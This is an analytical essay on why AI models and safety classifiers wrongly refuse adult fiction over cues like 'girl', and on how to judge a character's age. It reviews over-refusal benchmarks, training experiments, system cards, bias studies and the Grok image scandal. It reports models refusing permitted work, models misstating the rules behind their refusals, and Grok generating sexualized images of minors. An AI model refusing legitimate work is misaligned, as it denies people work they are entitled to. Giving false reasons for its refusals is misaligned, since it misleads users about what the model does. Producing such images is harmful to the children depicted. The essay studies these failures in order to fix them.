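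Röttger and colleagues built XSTest (2024) to measure this. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused about another 22%.

OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2025), is larger, with about 80,000 prompts in ten categories and a harder subset of 1,319. They used language models to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and other models to filter out any that remained harmful. Among the models they tested, those that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. One explanation is that developers had made models safer partly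 by making them more reluctant in general.

Refusal rates on these benchmarks are easy to misread because they can include correct refusals of unsafe prompts. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 41% of XSTest and its reasoning model o4-mini refused 76%. The total number of responses shows that the paper used all 450 prompts, of which 44% are unsafe. GPT-4.1's rate is therefore compatible with nearly perfect behavior, but o4-mini must have refused more than half of the safe prompts even if it refused every unsafe one. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

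Mittal's main experiment tested whether models follow the rules they claim to have. Llama-3.3-70B claimed that it always refuses requests in 36 of 45 harm categories, but its behavior matched those claims only about 21% of the time. So if a writer asks a chat model why it stopped a scene and it cites a strict rule against the word "girl", the answer reveals little about the real cause.

### Stock refusals as a cause

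The wording of the refusals used in training may be part of the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. They varied only the wording of the replies to the harmful requests. Some replies opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason, while others gave only the reason. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower numbers are better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which are collections of harmful requests.

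| Replies to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests complied with | MaliciousInstruct requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered. Reasons that named the requested act helped more than general remarks about "such a request".

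Kim and Kim also examined which words in a prompt most influenced the model's response. An isolated risky word had the most influence in 61% of 79 safe XSTest prompts after training with stock refusals, and in none after training with reasons alone.

Another of their experiments comes closest to showing how "girl" might come to trigger refusals. They chose five words, including "shoot" and "money", and trained a separate version of the model for each. In each version's training data, only the replies to requests containing the chosen word, about 51 of the 256, opened with a stock refusal. The "shoot" version answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word, compared with 88% for a version trained without stock refusals. The versions for the other four words still answered 88% to 90% of the "shoot" requests.

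The result for "money" was less clear. The model answered 60% of harmless requests about money when no training reply had a stock refusal, and 36% when the training data paired stock refusals with "money". But the rate also fell to 42% when the data paired them with any of the other words. So stock refusals seem to make the model less likely to answer unrelated requests, and even less likely to answer requests about the paired word.

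Starting every refusal with the same words may be part of why a model refuses safe requests. When Kim and Kim started every reply to a harmful request with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reason for refusing, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 71% when the replies gave the reason alone. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55%.

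These results support changing how developers write training data, but child safety requires more caution than the averages suggest. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral, another of the four models. These increases amount to only a few requests on a small test, and four tests with adversarial prompts showed no consistent loss of safety. A developer would still need to measure the method's effect on sexual content involving minors before adopting it, because Kim and Kim's keyword experiment did not involve characters' ages.

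Developers can also use a method called SCANS, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates a reply so that it refuses fewer harmless requests. In Kim and Kim's tests, SCANS raised the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 52% in the model trained on stock refusals. Training on reasons alone, without SCANS, had reached 71%, so correcting the training examples worked better than using SCANS to compensate for them.

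When a scene does sexualize a minor, a good training reply would name the deciding fact, as OpenAI's sample reply about the high-school freshman does. Training on such replies could teach the model to look for that kind of fact. This idea is extrapolated from requests about drugs and theft, but developers could easily test it.

The wording of a refusal also affects how a false positive feels to the writer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Most models tended to justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. Fewer refusals cited the developer's policy or the model's limitations. Because every prompt was harmful, the experiment doesn't show how models word mistaken refusals. If they use the same style, the writer of the nurse's story would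 face a moral accusation over one misread word.

### Guard models and their categories

Many guard models are language models. Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, uses 14 categories of harm. Child sexual exploitation and sexual content each have their own category, so a developer can record them separately. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the code of any category it flags. The developer can also use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score.

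OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, including one for sexual content involving anyone under 18 and one for sexual content in general. A high score in the first category means the text resembles examples OpenAI trained the classifier to flag. The score comes with no explanation, so a developer can't tell from it whether the classifier responded to a school grade or to the word "girl".

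Published error rates for guard models rarely show how often the models wrongly flag romances between adults. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 gives a false positive rate of 4% on English text in the company's own test, but that figure pools all the categories. The rate for child sexual exploitation could be higher or lower, and a rate for such romances would cover an even narrower set of text. In the invented product with 99,500 permitted conversations, a 4% rate would mean about 3,980 false positives, compared with 500 real violations.

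Anthropic runs classifiers on both prompts and replies, and reported in May 2025 that it had updated them with advice about signs of grooming from Thorn, a child-protection organization. Grooming often involves secrecy and separating a child from trusted adults, and a classifier can look for these signs without relying on adult-coded terms. Anthropic may also automatically modify a prompt that violates its policies. If it modified a writer's prompt by mistake, the writer might get an unexpectedly chaste continuation and never learn that a classifier was involved.

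Developers can sometimes reduce false positives without reporting a loss of protection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer classifier blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and described the safeguards as equally robust. Those blocks concern cybersecurity and biology, so the result is evidence that a large reduction is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that one has happened, or would be as easy, for child safety.

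### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns its policy from labeled examples, so changing the policy usually means collecting new examples and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) that instead take a written policy from the developer along with the text to judge. They reason about how the policy applies before classifying the text. NVIDIA later released a smaller model, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, which also accepts custom policies and can skip the reasoning when speed matters more.

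This design suits adult-coded terms because a developer could write that "girl" and "petite" don't establish that a character is a minor, that a school grade below college normally does, and that childlike emphasis violates the policy whatever the stated age. If the classifier still flags the nurse and the architect, a reviewer can see from its reasoning that it relied on "girl" and revise the policy the same day.

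However, the written reasoning may not show what caused the verdict. A model can react to a word and then produce a plausible argument for its decision. The underlying model also had its own safety training, so it may apply shortcuts learned there to a new policy. Developers therefore have to check the verdicts against labeled examples, even when the explanations sound sensible.

OpenAI's own results justify that caution. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger version succeeded less than half the time, though it still did slightly better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 model. That test is stricter than a single decision about one scene, so the result can't be turned into an error rate for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI also acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens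 of thousands of good examples can outperform the reasoning model, and that reasoning takes more time and computing power.

For this reason, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first in some of its systems and sends only the content they flag to a reasoning model. A classifier that reacts to "girl" does little harm there, because its flag only triggers a closer reading.

### Child-safety results in system cards

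AI companies' system cards, which report on the testing of new models, give the most direct evidence about current chat models. Anthropic's newest covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed some decline in the card's general safeguards results but was not worried. He suspects that the model was right and the grading rubric was wrong in many of the cases marked as failures.

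Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives detailed figures on child safety. Anthropic tested the model with single harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It also ran longer conversations in which another Claude model played a user trying to steer the conversation toward harm. Every model in the table below responded harmlessly to at least 99.8% of the single harmful requests. The table compares the API, which developers use to build their own products, with claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt.

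| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Appropriate throughout long conversations, API | Appropriate throughout long conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.17% | 84% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.15% | 0.19% | 86% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.63% | 1.35% | 88% | 96% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0.45% | 88% | 98% |

With its system prompt on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in every long conversation and refused only about one harmless request in 600. Without the system prompt, it behaved inappropriately in about one long conversation in six. The failures Anthropic describes include giving too much detail about how groomers operate and some technical help with systems for producing abusive material. Readers can't tell from these examples how often the model misjudged a fictional character's age. Anthropic advises developers who use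 the API to add their own safety instructions.

Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, reports that the model's child-safety results were comparable to those of Opus 5 and that it rarely refused harmless requests.

These low refusal rates can be compatible with frequent complaints from fiction writers. Anthropic describes its harmless prompts as sensitive in subject and appropriate to answer, but a set of questions about abuse prevention, with no love scenes, would fit that description. The prompts were also single requests, whereas a refusal in a roleplay may come only after many turns. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so a classifier could still stop a scene that the model itself would have written.

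Roleplay might also differ from single requests because of the claude.ai system prompt, which Anthropic publishes. After Claude refuses something on child-safety grounds, the prompt requires it to treat every later request in that conversation with "extreme caution". This makes sense when the first refusal was right, since someone who has asked for prohibited content may rephrase the request. If the first refusal was a false positive, though, the instruction can prolong the mistake, because Claude must apply the same caution when the writer explains that the nurse is 34.

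Another instruction tells Claude to refuse if it finds itself mentally reframing a request to make it appropriate. This is a sound precaution against inventing an innocent reading of a scene about a child. A model that relies on an age stated in the story's first line isn't inventing anything, but if it has learned to react to the word "girl", it might mistake this for reframing. Testing is needed to find out whether Claude makes this mistake.

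OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, instead reports how often the model avoided unsafe output, with a separate figure for sexual content involving minors. A model that refused every story would score perfectly on this measure. Some of OpenAI's earlier cards, including o1's, also measured over-refusal, but on mixed sets of harmless prompts such as XSTest. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so neither set of results describes OpenAI's current models.

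None of these system cards or benchmarks gives results for "girl", "petite", school costumes or step-relations in fiction about adults, though developers may well have tested such terms privately. OR-Bench includes a category for sexual content, but it covers many kinds of request, so a score on it doesn't show how a model treats these terms. Fable 5.1's 0.17% doesn't show this either, so it isn't proof that the problem has disappeared, just as Llama 2's 38% isn't proof that it persists.

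### Judging some girls as older than they are

Shortcuts can also make a system overestimate a character's age, which is the more dangerous mistake. Psychologists have found that adults tend to see Black children as older and less innocent than White children of the same age. This bias, called adultification, includes assumptions that Black girls are more defiant and more sexually experienced. A model trained on human writing could learn those assumptions.

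Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested Llama and GPT language models for this bias between November 2024 and April 2025. They first asked each model to rate Black, White, Asian and Latina girls from 1 to 5 on traits linked to adultification, such as maturity and not needing protection. They asked each question 50 times per group and included unrelated traits, such as kindness, for comparison. Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls an average of 4.83 on the adultification traits and White girls 3.10. Of the seven models with reported results, six rated Black girls higher and GPT-4o rated them lower.

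The average effect across models is smaller than the effect for Llama-3.1-70B. Black girls scored 0.62 points higher than White girls on the adultification traits, but they also scored 0.43 points higher on unrelated traits. Much of the gap may therefore reflect a general tendency to give Black girls higher scores. The remaining difference of about 0.19 points is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

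Castleman and Korolova then had the larger models write profiles of two girls of different races and make decisions about them, for example about school discipline. This method can reveal bias that a model avoids expressing when asked about race directly. The models assigned harsher consequences to Black girls more often than to White or Asian girls. They also more often presumed Black girls guilty and assumed that they were dating or sexually active. The strength of the bias varied by model.

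In the same study, people judged pictures from four image generators. In those from Meta's system and Playground, the Black girls looked older than the White girls and wore more revealing clothes. Pictures from Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no similar bias.

These experiments identify a plausible way for a safeguard to misjudge characters' ages in roleplay. They didn't measure how accurately a safeguard estimates those ages, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Race should make no difference when a text states that a character is 15, but without a stated age the system has to infer one from how the character talks, behaves and lives. A model that associates Black girls with maturity could set the age too high, and would then miss more violations involving Black characters than White ones.

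The same bias could lead a system to misread fewer scenes about Black women, because it would more readily take them for adults. A developer who checked only false positives might conclude that the system works especially well for those characters. If the developer then taught a classifier to accept signs of maturity in order to reduce over-refusal, the unequal protection could get worse, unless the developer also compared missed violations across racial groups.

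## Judging the whole scene: when an adult label holds and when it does not

The findings on adultification are a reason to estimate a character's age from the facts of her life, because an impression of maturity can reflect bias. A system can do this by asking four questions about a scene, in this order:

1. Whom does the age cue describe?
2. What do that character's job, history and relationships imply about age?
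3. Do those facts agree with the stated age, if there is one?
4. Does the writing show childlike emphasis?

The second question concerns facts such as school enrollment, a career or a long marriage. Confidence and a mature manner don't count, because a minor can have both. The fourth question comes last because a reader has to know who a description is about before judging what it emphasizes, but it outweighs the others. If the answer is yes, the scene ends, even if the character has a career, a mortgage and a stated age of 40.

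These four questions are the same kind of tool as the "decision rubrics" that OpenAI gives its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these rubrics, which set out what to weigh in a gray area "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The four questions are not any developer's official test.

### Why a stated age is weak on its own

Typing "she is 24" takes no effort, and someone who wants a prohibited scene has an obvious reason to do it. Economists call a message that takes no effort to send "cheap talk". If adult ages appear in violating scenes as often as in permitted ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the age doesn't help the system tell them apart.

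A stated age under 18 is as easy to type as an adult age but much more credible, because nobody gains by adding it to a story about adults. A system can therefore accept "she is 16" but check "she is 24" against the rest of the text.

The system has to judge which character the text as a whole presents, because a fictional character has no true age outside the text. A stated age is only one part of that text. Users can type in a job or a marriage just as easily, so a system that merely counted adult details would be as easy to satisfy as one that looked for a number. A nurse who worries about her shifts, her pension and her former husband is an adult throughout the story. But a job mentioned once deserves no more weight than a stated age if everything else describes a child.

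When a character's stated age conflicts with the facts of the scene, the system should accept the younger reading, since a missed violation does far more harm than a needless refusal. For example, it should treat as a minor a character who is said to be 19 but attends ninth grade with 14-year-old classmates.

### Childlike emphasis

A love scene can mention in passing that a woman of 26 is short, shy and fond of cartoons. The scene shows childlike emphasis only when her resemblance to a child becomes the source of the sexual interest.

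Such a scene should end whatever the character's stated age, because raising the age doesn't change what the writing sexualizes. If it did, anyone could make a prohibited scene acceptable by editing one word. The Sydney magistrate reasoned similarly when she convicted a novelist over a book about an 18-year-old who behaves like a toddler.

This test is less precise than an age cutoff, and careful readers will sometimes disagree, as they might about the 19-year-old student who sleeps with a stuffed toy. One mention of the toy is a character detail, and a model can continue the romance without bringing the toy into it. If the user keeps treating her childish habits as what makes her attractive, there is no longer any doubt and the model should stop.

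A system may also mistake some adults for children. A woman with dwarfism is much shorter than most adults, and a man may have a high voice all his life. A system that treats either trait as childlike would deny these characters any love story. Adults can have these traits, so the traits are a concern only if the writing uses them to present the character as a child.

### Four scenes and their verdicts

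The verdicts here apply only the rule on minors and assume a product that allows sexual scenes between adults.

The architect calls the nurse "girl" in their romance. She is 34, qualified more than a decade ago, and has a working life that fits her age. One endearment doesn't emphasize childlike traits, so the model should continue the scene.

In one story, a married couple put on school uniforms for an evening at home, and no ages are given. They have been married for eleven years and have a son in fifth grade, which indicates that they are adults. Marriage alone wouldn't prove this, because some places let people marry at 16 or 17. "Fifth grade" describes the son, who is away at his grandparents' house, and the uniforms are costumes. The model can continue without stated ages as long as the text keeps presenting the couple as two adults playing a game.

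The third request involves a college freshman and gives no other detail. The term describes the character in the scene and usually means an adult, but enough freshmen are 17 to exceed the 1% threshold in the earlier example. The model should write the story, including the romance, but leave out any sexual scene until the text establishes that the character is an adult. Refusing the whole story would be a mistake, because nothing in it suggests a child.

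The last character has a stated age of 18, but every other trait is a child's, including her schooling, speech, games and the way adults look after her. The answer to the third question therefore already points to a minor. If the scene is sexual, the model should decline without asking for clarification or suggesting an older age, since the same character at 25 would still be written as a child. If the story has nothing sexual or romantic in it, the rule doesn't apply and the model can write it.

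### When a later turn changes the age

The user can change a character's age at any point in a roleplay. If the user reveals during a sexual scene that a character is 16, the model has to stop, even though its earlier replies were acceptable when it wrote them. It also shouldn't summarize, polish or resume the earlier scene, because it now involves a minor.

A model's earlier replies don't oblige it to continue a scene. OpenAI tells its model not to let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI also tells the model to assume that earlier context still matters when it can't tell whether the user has changed the subject. So a character introduced as 15 is still 15 after the user stops mentioning the character's age.

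Raising a character's age deserves more suspicion than lowering it. If a model refuses a scene about a 16-year-old and the user then makes her 19, the user has learned from the refusal which fact to change, and the character is otherwise the same. The model should keep treating her as 16. A writer who answers a refusal by pointing out that a nurse in the scene is 34 is more credible if the opening lines already gave that age, because it was stated before anyone had a reason to supply it.

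A change in a character's age is sometimes a mistake, as when a user types 14 instead of 41 for a character with grown children. The model can pause, point out that the number contradicts everything else, and continue once the user has corrected it. It shouldn't give the same benefit of the doubt when the other details about the character could fit the lower age.

Because stories move through time, a record of each character's age should also include the point in the story at which it applies. An entry of "30" would be correct for a reunion scene but wrong for a flashback to the character's school days. The software should keep old entries when an age changes, so that it still has evidence that a character now listed as 19 was listed as 16 an hour earlier.

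A character can also become younger without the text stating a new age. Each message may add one more childish habit, and a check on the newest message alone could pass all of them, so the system has to compare the character with how she was at the start. Limits can weaken over a long conversation in other ways too. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes long chats in which a companion character for teenagers began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and gave teenagers access to sexual roleplay. Those failures concern young users, but a system can lose track of a character's age over many turns just as easily.

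### xAI's instruction about "teenage" and "girl"

xAI instructed its chatbot Grok 4 to assume good intent and avoid worst-case assumptions "without evidence". One example it gave was that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". The GitHub user pre63 posted a copy of the instructions as *Safety Instructions*, last active on 9 December 2025.

The same instructions forbid Grok to help create or distribute CSAM, "including any fictional depictions", but they limit refusals to requests that show "clear intent" to do something on the forbidden list. They also direct Grok to treat users as adults, avoid lecturing them, and place no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. xAI gave these rules priority over all Grok's other instructions.

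The sentence became controversial after Grok began altering photographs of real people. Fortune (2026) reported that in late December 2025 Grok apparently started granting many requests to alter images other people had posted on X. Many users asked it to put women in revealing clothes, and some of the people pictured were children. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) quotes Grok's apology for a sexualized image, made on 28 December, of two girls described in the apology as aged 12 to 16. A user had prompted Grok to write the apology, so it wasn't a statement by xAI.

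On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). The article also noted that the images of minors appeared to break xAI's own acceptable use policy. The same day, Grok's account attributed the images to "lapses in safeguards", as Reuters reported in *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). A day later, X's first official response blamed users and warned them of suspensions and legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

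xAI then restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced a technical block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, which Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says applied to subscribers as well. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, report that some users could still produce such images afterward. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok. His denial is narrower than the complaint, which was about sexualized images of minors whether or not they were naked.

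The published figures don't give a count of sexualized minors. The New York Times (2026) reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that just over three million of Grok's images were sexualized, but this total combines men, women and children. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 2%, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure can include 18-year-olds, who are adults, and images that aren't sexualized. Fortune reported that 30 images in the sample showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the 30 may be young adults, but even a small rate is serious when a system produces millions of images.

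### What the sentence gets right and leaves out

Belanger reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (Ars Technica, January 2026) that the guidelines on xAI's public GitHub page, last updated two months earlier, still included the instruction to Grok that "girl" doesn't always mean an underage girl. Her headline goes further than that instruction, since xAI had forbidden sexual images of underage girls.

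As a statement about English, the sentence is true of both words. But "teenage" is much stronger evidence of a minor than "girl", and "not necessarily" hides that difference. Chest pain doesn't necessarily mean a heart attack either, but a doctor should still examine the patient.

In that sentence, xAI didn't tell Grok to look for a stated age, compare it with the character's life or watch for childlike emphasis. The phrase "without evidence" makes this worse, because the word "teenage" in a sexual request is evidence of a minor. xAI could have kept the true part about "girl" and added that Grok should treat a teenage character with no credible adult age as a minor, and refuse sexual requests that emphasize childlike traits, whatever the stated age.

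The larger fault is that the "clear intent" test is about the user, while the ban is about the person depicted. A well-meaning user can ask for something that sexualizes a minor, and Grok should refuse it. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher interviewed by Belanger, called the instruction to assume good intent "silly" because the standard of clear intent gives the chatbot nothing to act on. He added that harmless requests can also produce harmful images. A swimming school might request a picture of a "girl model" at a swimming lesson, but an image generator may have learned to link those words with very young subjects or revealing clothes.

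Georges runs AetherLab, which sells safeguards to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in finding xAI's safeguards inadequate. His main recommendation is still sound. He would check the output as well as the request, using systems separate from the generator, whose own biases help cause the failures. Text output needs the same check because the model may add a child's traits that the user never mentioned.

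Like xAI, OpenAI tells its models to assume good intent, but it specifies that this default must never override higher-level instructions, and it places the ban on sexual content involving minors at the highest level. xAI listed its ban and its assumption of good intent in the same set of rules and made the ban depend on clear intent.

### Whether the sentence caused the images

There is some reason to suspect a connection. The instructions in pre63's copy also list image editing among Grok's abilities, so a model given the sentence about "girl" could have been handling requests for edits. An instruction to give users the benefit of the doubt would plausibly reduce refusals.

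But the timing fits poorly. If Belanger's date is right, the guidelines had been in place for about two months by early January, while the surge began in late December. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is that Grok had begun altering other people's photographs. The sentence could still have made Grok less likely to refuse the requests once they arrived.

The wording of the requests doesn't fit well either. Many users asked Grok to change "her" clothes without using "girl" or "teenage". DiResta and Szóka report that others asked for pictures of underage actresses, whose ages are public. A rule for interpreting ambiguous words has little bearing on a photograph of an identifiable child. Preventing those images required checking who was in the picture.

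It is also uncertain whether xAI was using the instructions it had published. After an earlier scandal in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that xAI had blamed a line in Grok's prompt that was missing from the history of its published prompts. He concluded that updating the public copy by hand was inadequate. Georges told Belanger that he didn't know what checks xAI runs internally. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford scholar who studies AI-generated abuse material, told PBS that she couldn't see inside Grok's safety systems.

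The sentence plausibly contributed, then, but there is no proof that it did. xAI could find out more by running the same requests with and without the sentence, but outsiders can't reproduce the full system. DiResta and Szóka add that strict US laws on possessing and viewing CSAM make it harder for companies to test whether their models produce it, and suggest that Congress protect good-faith testing.

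xAI kept the "clear intent" standard after the episode. It appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 31 December 2025 and in its June 2026 revision. Between the two, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described training the model to refuse requests "with a clear intent to violate the law, without over-refusing". A standard based on law suits fiction poorly, because a written story that sexualizes a minor can fall outside the US child-pornography statutes and still break every major developer's rules.

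xAI's own test of Grok 4.20 used several thousand prompts that violate its policy, and the rate of harmful answers rounded to zero. The system card has no separate result for child safety and no count of harmless requests refused, so it doesn't show how the model now treats "girl" or whether it avoids over-refusal. It does show that the wording of a system prompt matters. In an automated audit, system prompts that encouraged misuse led to violations 32% of the time with Grok 4.20, up from 16% with Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's better obedience to system prompts.

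### Asking about intent and asking about age

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the model never to ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The example, in the section on illicit behavior, is a user who wants the volume of a spherical bomb. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it asks whether the user plans to build one.

OpenAI doesn't give a reason there, but a plausible one is that people with bad intentions will deny them, while everyone else has to answer an accusation. In its account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can rely only on the current interaction and rarely knows a user's intent. For sexual content involving minors, the user's answer wouldn't matter anyway, because good intentions don't make the scene acceptable.

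The advice on intent doesn't rule out asking for a character's age, because that is a question about the story. But it has the same weakness, since the question reveals which answer the model will accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of scenes contains some signs of a child and that 5% of them are violations. When the model asks for the character's age, 98% of the users with permitted scenes and 90% of the users with violating ones give an adult age. Of the scenes with an adult answer, 4.6% are still violations.

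If the model asks about age and the user replies "16," that settles the matter and the model should decline. An adult answer does very little to rule out a violation, because the user may not be candid.

Asking the user for a character's age works best when the text leaves the age open and nothing in it suggests a child, as with the college freshman. If the user answers "19", that supplies the missing detail and fits her setting. Asking doesn't help when every trait of the character is a child's, because an adult age would still contradict those traits.

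### Responses short of refusal

A model has more choices than writing the scene or rejecting it, and each suits a different finding about the character.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The text presents adults and shows no childlike emphasis | The model may have misread the character |
| Settle the age from context | The cue is ambiguous, but earlier text answers it | The software may have dropped the relevant lines |
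| Continue without sexual detail | The age is open, or the product limits explicit scenes | A tamer version may still sexualize a minor |
| Decline and give the accurate reason | The character is a minor, or the writing shows childlike emphasis | The user may change the stated age and try again |

Settling the age from context is usually the least intrusive choice. The model rereads the opening, finds that the nurse is 34, and continues without raising the question with the writer. If the software has dropped the opening, the model can check the saved record of ages. If neither is available, it can continue with a scene at work or a dinner with old friends and wait for the character's life to become clear. It shouldn't invent adult facts for a character who otherwise seems to be a child.

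A suggestive scene can sexualize a child without being explicit, so keeping the sexual tension, as OpenAI's approved reply does in the train example, would be wrong for a minor. If a college freshman's age is unstated, the model can write a romance but should avoid sexual tension as well as explicit acts until the text establishes that the character is an adult.

When the model declines, it should give the actual reason. It can say "This scene presents the character as a child" when the scene emphasizes childlike traits, or "I don't write explicit scenes" when the limit is on adult content. Developers who worry that an honest reason will help people rephrase can keep it general, without listing the words or traits that mattered. Changing the character's stated age won't make a scene acceptable if the system judges the character as written.

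## Measuring wrongful refusals without missing real violations

When a model refuses the romance between the nurse and the architect, it might have refused the same scene without the word "girl". To check whether the word caused the refusal, a tester can send the scene twice, once with "girl" and once with the nurse's name in its place, and compare the replies. Two prompts that are identical except for one cue are called a matched pair.

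### Writing the pairs

Every scene in this half of the test should comply with the developer's rules. The characters have stated adult ages and adult jobs, and nothing goes further than a kiss. An explicit scene would fall under the separate limits on adult content, and an uncertain age would make the right answer unclear.

The replacement needs to be as carefully chosen as the cue. School costumes can become pirate costumes, and a 19-year-old college freshman can become a 19-year-old bakery apprentice. Step-relations are harder to replace because changing "stepbrother" to "neighbor" also removes the family taboo, so any difference in refusals might come from a rule on incest themes.

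Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, used a similar design to study lawyers' requests. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts to four small open models, with and without an opening phrase that presented the user as a defense lawyer or as counsel to a supreme court. The phrase significantly increased refusals in three of the four models. The effect also appeared with paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the supreme court phrase and 69.0% with it.

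A line such as "all characters are adults" could backfire in the same way, though Kucherenko and colleagues didn't test one. A separate set of pairs should test such lines. In every other pair, both versions should give the characters' ages in the same words.

The scenes also need to differ from one another, because two hundred pairs made by rewording ten stories would mostly measure how a model treats those ten stories. Refusals can also depend on how the instructions are phrased. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that, on a task about offensive language, models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't force them to answer.

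### Repeating the test and labeling the replies

A model's reply is partly random, so one run can mislead. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each. Depending on the model, the label changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Some labels changed even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. The study used small models and harmful requests, so the rates may not apply to a current chatbot writing a love scene.

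Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Consumer apps usually hide the temperature setting, so several runs are safer there. The tester can then give each scene its most common label, as Mittal did with three runs per prompt. Repeated runs make each label more reliable, but they don't increase the number of scenes tested.

The tester labels each reply as a full refusal, a partial reply or a full reply. A reply that continues the story but leaves out the kiss is partial. The tester also records whether the model cited the involvement of a minor, explicitness, another rule or no reason.

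Testers often use another language model to label the replies. In Larsen's study, two such judges agreed on only 89.1% of the labels they both assigned. The word "girl" might also affect a judge's label, so the tester should mask it in the replies before sending them to the judge. People should then check the pairs whose labels differ, along with a random sample of the rest.

The test should cover the finished product, including its filters and system prompt. Some pairs should introduce the cue late in a long conversation. An outside tester should first get the developer's permission, since a safeguard could misclassify the scenes and suspend the account.

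### Subtracting refusals that the cue didn't cause

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester runs 200 pairs for "girl" and counts full refusals.

| | Refused without "girl" | Answered without "girl" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with "girl" | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Answered with "girl" | 4 | 142 | 146 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The model refused 27% of the scenes containing "girl", but it also refused 17% of the same scenes without the word. The difference is the cue-attributable refusal rate:

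(24 − 4) / 200 = 10 percentage points.

The 30 pairs that the model refused both times don't measure the effect of "girl", because the model may refuse romance in general. The four refusals in the other direction probably come from random variation, and a similar number of the 24 may as well, so the formula subtracts the four from the 24.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the result. It uses only the 28 pairs in which the two versions got different labels. If "girl" had no effect, those pairs should split about evenly. The test statistic is

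(24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 5 to 15 percentage points, so the tester can be confident that "girl" increases refusals but much less sure of the size of the increase.

The tester should repeat the calculation for partial replies, because a developer can reduce full refusals by making the model leave out the romance without saying so.

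### What 200 scenes can show

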